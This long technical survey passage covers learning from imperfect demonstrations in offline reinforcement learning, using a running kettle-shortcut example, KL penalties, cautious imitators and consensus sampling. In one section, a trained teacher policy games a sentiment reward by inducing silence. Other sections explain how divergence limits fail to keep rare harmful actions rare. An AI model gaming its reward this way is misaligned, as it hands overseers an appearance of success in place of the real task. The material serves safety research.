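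Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 visits to one state, and the episode ends after the decision made there. In 995 of them, the operator carries the kettle along a safe route and earns a reward of 1.0. In the other five, the operator takes a shortcut past a guest's face and earns 1.2 for finishing sooner. Nothing in the data marks the shortcut as unsafe.

| Learner | Chance of taking the shortcut |
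|---|---|
| Behavior cloning, sampled | 0.5% |
| Behavior cloning, greedy | 0% |
| Distribution constraint (KL penalty of strength 0.05) | 22% |
| Softmax over recorded actions (temperature 0.05) | 98% |
| Support rule, ε = 0.1% | 100% |
| Support rule, ε = 1% | 0% |

With the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by e^(reward/0.05) and rescales the results. The extra 0.2 of reward therefore multiplies the odds of taking the shortcut rather than the safe route by about 55. The softmax row uses the same exponential but leaves out the demonstrator's probabilities, so an action's frequency has no effect as long as the action appears in the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes an algorithm of this kind, InAC, and presents its independence from the demonstrator's frequencies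 as an advantage, which it is when the rare action is a good one.

Under the support rule, whether the policy can take the shortcut depends on whether ε is above or below 0.5%, the shortcut's observed rate. But five cases in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16% to 1.16% for the demonstrator's true rate. A demonstrator with a true rate of 0.3% would take the shortcut five or more times in 18% of datasets this size, and one with a true rate of 0.8% would take it five or fewer times in 19% of them. So if an engineer sets ε at 0.5%, whether the rule allows the shortcut depends largely on chance.

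In practice a network has to estimate β from similar states, which adds another source of error. If the same arm movement is common and harmless in an empty kitchen, the network's estimate for the shortcut may be well above the threshold.

Some recent methods have no adjustable threshold. *ReFORM* (2026) keeps the learner within the support by construction, but that support includes any action with a probability above zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates rewards with implicit Q-learning, a popular algorithm which estimates a state's value from recorded actions only and weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates. As that imbalance grows, the estimate approaches the value of the best recorded action, however rare. The five shortcuts raise the state's estimated value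 from 1.000 to only 1.009 if underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, but to 1.167 if they count 999 times as much.

### When the count matters

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) sets a threshold on the number of examples of an action instead of its probability. ECMO machines add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body, and the dataset records how clinicians treated children on them. If clinicians took an action too few times in similar states, the learned policy takes it as often as they did. The policy then gives the remaining probability to the best action that meets the threshold. With a minimum of ten examples, this method would take the kettle shortcut 0.5% of the time, as the operator did, but with a minimum of five, it would take the shortcut every time.

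Another approach is pessimism, which lowers an action's value by a larger amount when there are fewer examples of it. Suppose the learner subtracts 0.5/√n from the average reward of an action recorded n times. With five examples, the shortcut scores 1.2 − 0.224 = 0.976 and the safe route scores 1.0 − 0.016 = 0.984, so the learner takes the safe route. A sixth example raises the shortcut's score to 0.996, so the learner takes the shortcut every time.

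More data of the same quality therefore makes this learner less safe. A dataset ten times as large would contain about 50 shortcuts, with a penalty of only 0.07, although the operator's mistake rate is still 0.5%. If there are plenty of safe examples, the learner chooses the shortcut once the data contain more than roughly (0.5/Δ)² examples of it, where Δ is the shortcut's advantage in reward. For an advantage of 0.02, that is about 625 examples. The support rule depends on the mistake's rate at the decision, and pessimism depends on its count, but neither depends on its share of the whole dataset.

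The recorded reward can mislead the learner even if it correctly measures everything that happened. Suppose the shortcut scalds the guest once in 100 attempts, and each scalding subtracts 100 points. The shortcut's true average reward is then 0.2, far below the safe route's. But there is a 95% chance that none of the five recorded attempts caused an accident, and the learner would then see an average of 1.2. Even with 50 attempts, there is a 61% chance of seeing no accidents. Pessimism of this strength is far too weak to account for such a rare and serious harm.

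Engineers sometimes give rare actions more influence on purpose. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2023) notes that when most recorded runs earn low returns, a policy kept close to the data mostly imitates poor behavior. Its method gives more weight to actions with high returns. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) reports large gains from a similar approach when only 1% to 10% of the data came from high-return runs. If the reward favors speed, this weighting would also give the five fast kettle runs more influence.

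### Why wrong rewards sometimes lead to safe policies

Pessimism can also make a learner insensitive to its reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms. On some datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards still performed well, occasionally better than agents trained on the true rewards. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, they stayed upright longer than agents trained only to copy the demonstrator.

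A small grid with a key and a patch of lava shows how this happens. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching the lava. Recording stopped whenever a run touched the lava, while a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learner subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n and assumes the worst about anything beyond the data, so it treats a run that stopped early as the worst possible outcome. The learner found the same policy with each of three wrong rewards, and that policy reaches the key, while a clone trained on the same data failed.

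Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximizing the recorded reward while staying within the data for as long as the task continues. They call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the reward hardly matters. They call this property of a dataset positive data bias, and it often arises because people stop recording when something goes wrong.

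The effect was strongest where bad runs were short, as with the hopping robot, whose runs ended when it fell. In another task, every run lasted 1,000 steps however badly the robot moved, and agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than the demonstrator. When that task's data mixed expert and mediocre runs, performance got worse as the reward moved further from the true one. Diverse datasets also weakened the effect, because they gave the agents more ways to stay within the data. Another experiment used 15 robot arm tasks, each with 10 runs from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. On these tasks, the two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally matched or beat cloning, even with wrong rewards.

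The kettle data lack this protection. All five dangerous runs continued normally and delivered the tea, so a learner can swing the kettle and still stay within the data. Li and colleagues mention this type of exception, in which an expert takes very bad actions with small probability. Imitation may still work well in that case, but the data don't have the positive bias that their theorem needs. If a supervisor had stopped each dangerous run as the kettle approached the guest, the recordings would contain no way to continue from that point, and a pessimistic enough learner would avoid the swing even if it earned more reward.

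A further experiment deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and ran the two pessimistic algorithms unchanged. They performed about as well as the best specialized safety method on each task, except those that involved moving in a circle. The paper describes these results as preliminary. Deleting the unsafe steps also requires someone to label them first.

### What safety labels change

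In offline safe reinforcement learning, each recorded step has a safety cost as well as a reward, such as 1 when the kettle passes close to a face and 0 otherwise. The learner no longer has to infer danger from how often the demonstrator did something. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, give the usual formulation:

maximize expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ l and KL(π‖β) ≤ ε

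Here l is the permitted total cost, and ε, previously a probability threshold, now limits how far the learned policy π may depart from the demonstrator's policy β. If l is zero, the learner can never take the shortcut. If l is 0.1, the highest-reward policy takes it 10% of the time, provided the KL limit ε allows this. That is 20 times the operator's rate, even though every shortcut in the data is correctly labeled. Tests often permit some cost. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets the limit at 10 for each of its tasks.

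Keswani and colleagues take a stricter approach, treating each state separately. A state is feasible if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. They train their policy to increase reward in feasible states and reduce violations in infeasible ones. If the state is feasible but the recorded action appears unsafe, they leave that record out of policy training. The kettle swing would be left out if its label were correct, because the operator also had a safe route. Their method met the cost limit on every benchmark task they evaluated.

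Wang and Zhang also estimate which states are feasible, which requires a support threshold, p_min. Their method keeps a state if it estimates a probability of at least p_min that the demonstrator's actions there lead to a safe continuation. If p_min is too low, errors in the estimate let unsafe states through. If it is too high, the method rejects states from which a safe but unusual action would have worked. On a simulated drone task, raising p_min from 0.5% to 20% greatly reduced the safety cost but lowered the reward. At 30%, the reward fell further and the cost rose again. They chose 10%, and their method met the cost limit on all 17 tasks.

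Gong and colleagues' own method, TraC, labels whole runs, dividing them into safe and unsafe by their total cost. The desirable set contains the safe runs with the highest rewards, and the undesirable set contains the safe runs with the lowest rewards and all the unsafe runs. TraC then scores each run by how much more likely its actions are under the learned policy than under a policy cloned from the whole dataset. Training raises this score for desirable runs and lowers it for undesirable ones.

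A few bad runs can have a large effect under this scheme because the engineers choose the relative weight of the two sets. If the undesirable set contained only the five kettle runs, the desirable set contained the other 995, and both sets had equal total weight, each kettle run would count 199 times as much as a safe run, before smaller adjustments for reward. But TraC has no labels for single actions, so it would have to infer which of the 200 decisions was bad by comparing runs.

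Gong and colleagues tested TraC on 38 tasks in three sets of simulated environments. In the table, a safe policy has an average cost of at most 1, and higher rewards are better.

| Method | Robot navigation and speed | Short robot tasks | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all runs | cost 3.03, reward 0.46 | cost 3.36, reward 0.64 | cost 2.06, reward 0.42 |
| Cloning only safe runs | cost 0.75, reward 0.34 | cost 0.82, reward 0.52 | cost 0.58, reward 0.18 |
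| TraC | cost 0.92, reward 0.40 | cost 0.52, reward 0.61 | cost 0.55, reward 0.53 |

Removing the unsafe runs before cloning was enough to bring the average cost below the limit in all three sets, but TraC earned more reward. When trained only on undesirable runs, TraC earned very little reward and was sometimes very unsafe, since it had no examples of what to do instead. Training only on desirable runs worked fairly well, and using both worked best.

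Labeling whole runs also takes much less work than labeling every step. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs only a few runs labeled as undesirable, along with many unlabeled ones, and uses neither rewards nor step-by-step costs.

### When the data contain too few mistakes

Recorded mistakes become useful when the data has safety labels, but careful operators make few mistakes. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor who stops the recording when a robot is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is still safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. If the dataset contains only runs like this, no step has a safety cost, and a learner may treat that last state as safe as any other.

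To study this, they removed all the unsafe data from 17 simulated navigation and speed tasks, keeping at most 100 unsafe steps per task for checking. Cloning the remaining data didn't produce a safe policy on any of the 17 tasks. Their own method, PROCO, creates the missing mistakes in simulation:

1. Train a model on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Give a language model a written description of the safety rule, and have it write a cost function that is stricter than the rule.
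3. Check that this function flags all of the 100 unsafe steps and a reasonable share of the safe ones. If it doesn't, ask the language model to revise it.
4. Start from recorded states, simulate a few steps ahead with some random variation in the actions, and keep the simulated runs that become unsafe.
5. Use these runs to estimate which states are infeasible, then train the policy with an existing offline safety algorithm.

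Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three such algorithms. A task counts as safe if the average cost is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Change in average cost | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 10.70 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 4.96 to 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 6.99 to 1.44 | 0.38 to 0.19 |

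The method greatly improved safety but also greatly reduced reward. Some of the earlier reward came from unsafe behavior, so part of the loss was unavoidable. The method depends on the quality of the simulation and the cost function. Safety fell considerably without the simulated runs, and it was poor when the team skipped the checks in step 3.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary offline algorithms learn to behave safely from data with the unsafe steps deleted. The choice of algorithms may explain the difference. The two that Li's team used avoid actions that eventually lead out of the data, so they would tend to avoid a state where every recording stops. Xue and colleagues tested neither. They did test another algorithm with conservative value estimates, but it was safe on only 3 of the 17 tasks, so conservative estimates alone are evidently not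 enough.

Xue and colleagues also returned 10%, 20%, 50% and then all of the unsafe data to the training sets. FISOR with PROCO was much safer than FISOR alone when unsafe data were scarce. With all of the unsafe data, PROCO still improved safety but reduced reward. PROCO became moderately less safe as the team added unsafe data, even though it had more real mistakes to learn from. They suspect the cause is a cloning term in policy training, which copies the unsafe actions along with the safe ones.

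## Keeping unlikely actions unlikely: cautious imitators and limits on divergence

A rare action that just passes a support threshold can still become the learner's only choice. Two other approaches try to keep each action about as likely as it was for the demonstrator. One has an imitator ask for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. The other lets a learner pursue reward but penalizes it for departing from an imitator's probabilities.

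### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator for environments that never restart. Earlier theory assumes repeated episodes, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Without restarts, the imitator has to learn while it acts.

It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each a complete policy with a prior weight. The list can be infinite, but the weights add up to one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that gave that action a high probability. At each decision, the imitator does the following:

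1. Rank the models by their current weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over, let the demonstrator choose instead.

Suppose a guest sits down at the table and the imitator has three models of the tea operator. The first has a weight of 70% and never swings the kettle past a guest. The second has a weight of 29% and swings it past a guest 60% of the time, and the third has a weight of 1% and always does. If α is 5%, the imitator drops the third model. The lowest probability that either remaining model gives is 0% for the swing and 40% for the safe path, so the imitator takes the safe path 40% of the time and otherwise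 hands over to the operator. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models, so it is more cautious and asks for help more often.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Let w be the prior weight of the model that matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator never drops this model with probability at least 1 − α/w, so they advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. Now take an event that would happen within t decisions with probability P if the demonstrator made them all. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens and the true model is never dropped is at most

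t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³

where x = t²s/(27P), s = A(24/w + 12)/α³ and A is the number of available actions. The theorem assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The bound approaches zero as P does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/P))³. In the tea task of 200 decisions, suppose there are only two actions, w is 50% and α is 0.5%. Even with these generous assumptions, the bound falls below 100% only if P is below about 1 in 10^14,650. Making α ten times smaller multiplies that exponent by ten. The imitator also has up to a 1% chance (α/w) of dropping the true model at some point, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem shows that some protection exists in principle, but it gives no useful limit on accidents with realistic probabilities.

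The imitator's rule implies a more practical estimate. As long as the imitator keeps the true model among its candidates, its own probability of choosing an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. If it asks for help with probability θ, the demonstrator's choices add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. If θ stays at or below 1% throughout a run of 200 decisions, no event can become more than 1.01^200, or about 7.3, times as likely. An accident that the demonstrator would cause once in a million runs would then happen at most about seven times in a million runs.

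This estimate is useful only if requests for help become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that they do by showing that the expected sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most s. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

In their toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities, or as soon as a recommendation lacks a feature the client always requires.

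With α set at 10^−14, the imitator requested help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Only about 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation for a client, so the imitator requested help with roughly 4% of recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the models it still considered plausible gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest value, 11%.

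The theorem would have allowed far more questions. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10^50. But the example is easy, because the true demonstrator is on a short list of models that the imitator can check in full.

### What the cautious imitator can't prevent

The theorems require the true demonstrator to be on the list of models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. Choosing α also requires estimating w, for which they can offer no general guidance.

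The learner in NAIL only queries the demonstrator for the action they would take, but this imitator waits for the demonstrator to take over. It therefore also needs someone on hand for as long as it runs, and waiting has to be safe. An operator who takes over with a guest at the table will still usually swing the kettle.

The imitator will also learn to do so. An accurate model of this operator gives the swing a probability of 62.5%, and the imitator's probabilities converge to that model's as evidence accumulates. Like a clone that samples its actions, the imitator ends up making the demonstrator's mistakes as often as the demonstrator does. The method keeps the learner from adding new harms, but it doesn't remove those it copies from the demonstrator.

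The number of questions may be a more serious obstacle. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post presenting the imitator, described a difficult case with N models, one of them right, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a different wrong model predicts something other than the right action. The imitator can't distinguish these two situations, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and the commenter thought w was probably below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human.

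One of the imitator's designers agreed about the worst case but called it preposterous in practice, because most wrong models would mispredict ordinary behavior early on and each observation would eliminate a large fraction of them. Another commenter proposed a rule that would need fewer questions when the models are deterministic and there are two actions. If the dangerous models have a total prior weight of at most e, the imitator can safely act whenever the models favoring one action outweigh the others by more than e. This would take on the order of log(1/e) + e/w questions. With e at 1% and w at 0.1%, that is around 17, compared with up to 1,000 in the difficult case. The first commenter accepted the argument but thought e/w might be 2^100 or more. Neither side had evidence about how much weight a real learner would give to dangerous models.

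### How a reward changes an imitator's probabilities

Engineers often want a system to do better than its demonstrators, so they train an imitator first and then optimize it for reward. To keep the result close to the imitator, they subtract a penalty for KL divergence:

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the imitator (the base policy), π is the new policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

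The best policy with the penalty has a simple form. For a single decision, the objective is the sum over actions of π(a)r(a) − βπ(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), where r(a) is the reward for action a. The probabilities must add up to one, which a Lagrange multiplier λ takes into account. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

r(a) − β(ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives

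π(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a)e^(r(a)/β) over all actions. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the base policy gives a dangerous shortcut a probability of 0.1% and every other action earns the same, slightly lower reward. An advantage of 7β multiplies the odds of the shortcut by e^7, or about 1,097. The odds rise from 1:999 to about 1.1:1, so the new policy takes the shortcut 52% of the time.

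| Reward advantage of the shortcut | New probability | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3β | 2% | 0.04 nats |
| 5β | 13% | 0.5 nats |
| 7β | 52% | 2.9 nats |
| 10β | 96% | 6.4 nats |
| unlimited | 100% | 6.9 nats |

Even a policy that takes the shortcut every time diverges from the base policy by only ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats. A rarer action gets only slightly more protection, because each tenfold drop in its base probability adds just 2.3 nats to the maximum divergence. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, the policy will take it half the time once its advantage reaches 13.8β. No reward can make the policy take an action whose base probability is exactly zero, because taking it even occasionally would make the divergence infinite.

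A weak divergence penalty leaves the base policy with almost no influence on the trained policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty weight β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies language models trained with unreliable checkers. If the checker's errors favor bad outputs, any penalty keeps the share of bad outputs below 100%, but that share can get arbitrarily close to 100% as β shrinks.

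### Why a good imitator can be a weak constraint

These calculations took the shortcut's base probability as given. But the base policy only approximates the demonstrator, and it can assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes the KL penalty unreliable.

A policy that stays close to a good imitator can still be far from the person it imitates. Suppose a trusted operator never takes a particular shortcut, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence from the operator to the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitator is nearly perfect by the usual training measure. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the operator.

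An ideal Bayesian imitator makes this problem worse in unfamiliar situations because it can't rule out odd behavior there. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the demonstrator well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts whatever action earns the most reward. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so more data can't change their relative weights.

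If the modification takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its belief to programs of the second kind. With Δ at 10 bits, that share would be about 0.1%, and a reward-seeking policy could switch to the new behavior with about 6.9 nats of divergence from the imitator. Real modifications would take more than 10 bits, but the total divergence stays nearly fixed however long the behavior continues, because after a few actions of the new kind, the imitator assigns high probability to more of them.

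Δ depends mainly on how short a program can be and still describe the triggering event and the reward. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have then already occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

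Cohen and colleagues also consider limiting total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities instead of their ratios, but this wouldn't solve the problem. Under such a limit, the only actions whose probability increases are the ones that maximize reward, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly. A limit on KL divergence at least keeps an action's probability at zero if the base policy gives it zero probability.

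### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of the argument, the team used Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation. The teacher was a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning with Mixtral as its base policy. After each student reply, the teacher earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how positive a separate program scored the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

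The team first tried the usual constant penalty on divergence but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the teacher found a strategy with high reward, the penalty became negligible, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total divergence couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained four teachers with the 10-nat limit, discarding one that had learned too little, and three with the 20-nat limit.

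The teachers learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point, so a long silent exchange earns a steady reward. With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish the silence and then needed little to maintain it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence every time but still used most of its budget trying.

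In automated comparisons by GPT-3.5, the untrained base model's teaching beat that of the 10-nat teachers 85% of the time and that of the 20-nat teachers 89% of the time. In longer conversations, silence remained about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to limit the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token.

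A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior certain if the base policy gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The team doubts that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering personal remarks with silence, and concludes that the base model probably overestimates the probability of such simple behavior. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the rate in the training data.

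The experiment supports only part of the theory. The base model gave some probability to simple, odd behavior, and the reward amplified it. But silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy, whereas the theorem relies on reward-seeking itself having a short description. The experiment also used only one artificial task with an easily exploited reward, and it involved no new kind of event or dangerous action.

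### Using the cautious imitator as the base policy

Cohen and colleagues address this by measuring the new policy's divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the models the imitator keeps include the true demonstrator, it gives every action a probability no higher than the demonstrator does. Lowering the base policy's probabilities can only increase the new policy's divergence from it, so any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Such a policy also gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take.

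Using a cautious imitator sometimes leaves the optimizer unable to act. If the kept models disagree strongly, no action may have enough probability to stay within the divergence limit, so the optimizer has to be able to decline and call for a human. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the cautious imitator experimentally, because nobody knew how to approximate it well for a language model. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible.

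The remedy also doesn't help with the demonstrator's own rare mistakes. If the operator takes the shortcut 0.1% of the time, the accurate model gives it a probability of 0.1%, and a policy that always takes it is again only 6.9 nats from the operator's. The divergence from the cautious imitator may be somewhat larger if another kept model gives the shortcut a lower probability, but this protection disappears as the models' predictions converge.

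In replies to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that people can judge a wider range of results than methods, and might reward a cure for malaria reached by steps they would never have taken. The team concedes that the method could limit superhuman performance and aims only for results that are decently superhuman and not catastrophic. A third reader suggested, but hadn't tried, measuring divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the whole conversation would have to look normal too. Mutual silence might fail that test even though each silent turn seems to add little divergence.

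### Combining several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related rule that engineers can run on existing models. It takes k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then computes the probability that every model gives to this output, and accepts the output with probability

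(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects the output, it tries again, up to R times, and returns no answer if every attempt fails. An output that is likely under only one model is unlikely to be accepted.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output over R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If each of those models produces a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time, the risk over four rounds is at most 0.4%. A KL budget is a much weaker limit, because a budget of 6.9 nats allows the risk to rise from 0.1% to 100%.

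A test of consensus sampling on image generation used three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 prompts. With one round it declined to answer 37% of the time, and with four rounds it always answered. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out an unsafe rate as high as 12%. The unsafe source was also easy to catch because it gave all its probability to its own coded image.

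The safe models also have to overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. Even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts because their wording differs, and the algorithm would then almost always decline to answer. They overlap much more on short or tightly specified answers.

The rule could suppress some demonstrator mistakes if each model learned from different recordings. Earlier work on copyright, which inspired Kalai and colleagues, trained separate models on separate parts of the data so that text memorized by only one model could not reach the output. A slip recorded once would likewise affect only one model, and the others would outvote it. But a systematic mistake would appear in every part of the data, so all the models would agree on it.

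### Penalties in current training

Training runs often don't optimize the penalized objective exactly. Engineers can't compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that some common ways of using these estimates produce the wrong training update on average. One has no effect on average, as if there were no penalty, and made training unstable in several runs. The version used in GRPO, a popular algorithm, trained stably but also doesn't optimize the intended objective. Models trained with the one correct version tested did better on mathematics and on unrelated science questions. Shah and colleagues didn't measure whether the correct version kept rare harmful outputs rare.

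According to *fg-expo* (2026), the training method DAPO removes the penalty to allow freer exploration, while other methods keep its strength fixed throughout training. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps rare actions rare.

A robot's base policy can also have the opposite problem of being too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes policies cloned from demonstrations that allow almost no variation around their most likely action. The penalty for any other action then becomes very large, and training becomes unstable or stalls. Near-zero probabilities block useful alternatives as well as harmful ones, and an ordinary clone, unlike the cautious imitator, has no way to request help.

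Another option is to make the reward cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, to underrate outputs it can't judge reliably. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. If a rare mistake earns no extra reward, optimization shouldn't amplify it. But that depends on the reward model rating the mistake low, and one trained on the judgments of people who approved all five kettle swings probably wouldn't.

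## Robots and vehicles trained on imperfect human demonstrations

In robot experiments, researchers seldom insert one particular mistake at a known rate. They usually vary the operators' skill, the share of poor demonstrations or the amount of random noise in each action. A result for one of these doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### Experienced and inexperienced operators

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) varied the operators' skill and the share of demonstrations from less skilled operators. It used robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations that people recorded by steering a simulated robot arm. In the Square task, the arm places a square nut on a rod, and in the Can task, it moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. Robomimic labels two of its six operators "Better" because they were experienced and two "Worse" because they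 were not. Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations per task.

The team trained 768 policies on Square and 216 on Can, using between 10 and 100 demonstrations for each policy. Every policy then made 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds. The team recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could apply shorter time limits afterwards without running new tests.

Within robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds, about 62 demonstrations by the Worse operators led to the same success rate on Square as 40 by the Better ones. The table applies the team's ratios to a baseline of 40 Better demonstrations. All the training sets in a column lead to the same success rate.

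| Training set | Square, 25 s | Square, 100 s | Can, 25 s | Can, 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Better | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| All Worse | 62 | 44 | 75 | 64 |
| Half and half, predicted | 49 | 42 | 52 | 49 |
| Half and half, measured | 55 | 48 | 57 | 54 |

On the Square task, slowness explains most of the gap in success rate between policies trained on the Better and Worse operators' demonstrations. The Worse operators' demonstrations lasted almost twice as long, and 13 of their 100 ran past the 25-second limit. Policies trained on all 100 succeeded in 35% of attempts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. With the same extra time, policies trained on the Better operators' demonstrations improved only from 55% to 57%. On the Can task, the longer limit removed only about a quarter of the gap.

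The policies closely copied the demonstrators' slowness, which was a habit rather than an occasional mistake. In attempts that needed only one grasp, the Worse policies took 1.95 times as long as the Better ones to move from grasp to goal, compared with 1.74 times as long in the demonstrations. The policies may have slightly exaggerated the slowness, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The "predicted" row assumes that a demonstration is as useful in a mixed set as in a set from its own group. Mixed sets needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted on Square (95% interval of 6% to 21%) and 9% more on Can. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit on Square, replacing half of the Worse demonstrations with Better ones lowered the success rate from 52% to 47%.

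One possible cause was the training software, which draws short sequences from the recordings and so uses long demonstrations more often. The Worse operators supplied half of the mixed set's demonstrations but 66% of its training sequences. When the team retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often, the extra drop in performance was still 14%.

Differences in pace are a more likely cause. If one operator moves quickly and another slowly, they respond to the same input with different actions, and Guo and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation. They also found that, with 40 demonstrations in total, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high when all of them came from one of the two Better operators as when they came from both. Unlike pooling games from hundreds of weak chess players, which removes individual blunders, pooling demonstrations from two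 or four robot operators apparently gives the policy conflicting habits.

Poor demonstrations did harm when they replaced good ones, but they still helped when added to them. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to a set of 40 Better ones improved the policy as much as adding about 18 more Better ones would have.

Operators can also become better teachers. In two experiments with 30 and 36 participants, Sena and Howard found that feedback about what the robot had learned raised novices' teaching efficiency by roughly 170% to 180%, by the researchers' own measure.

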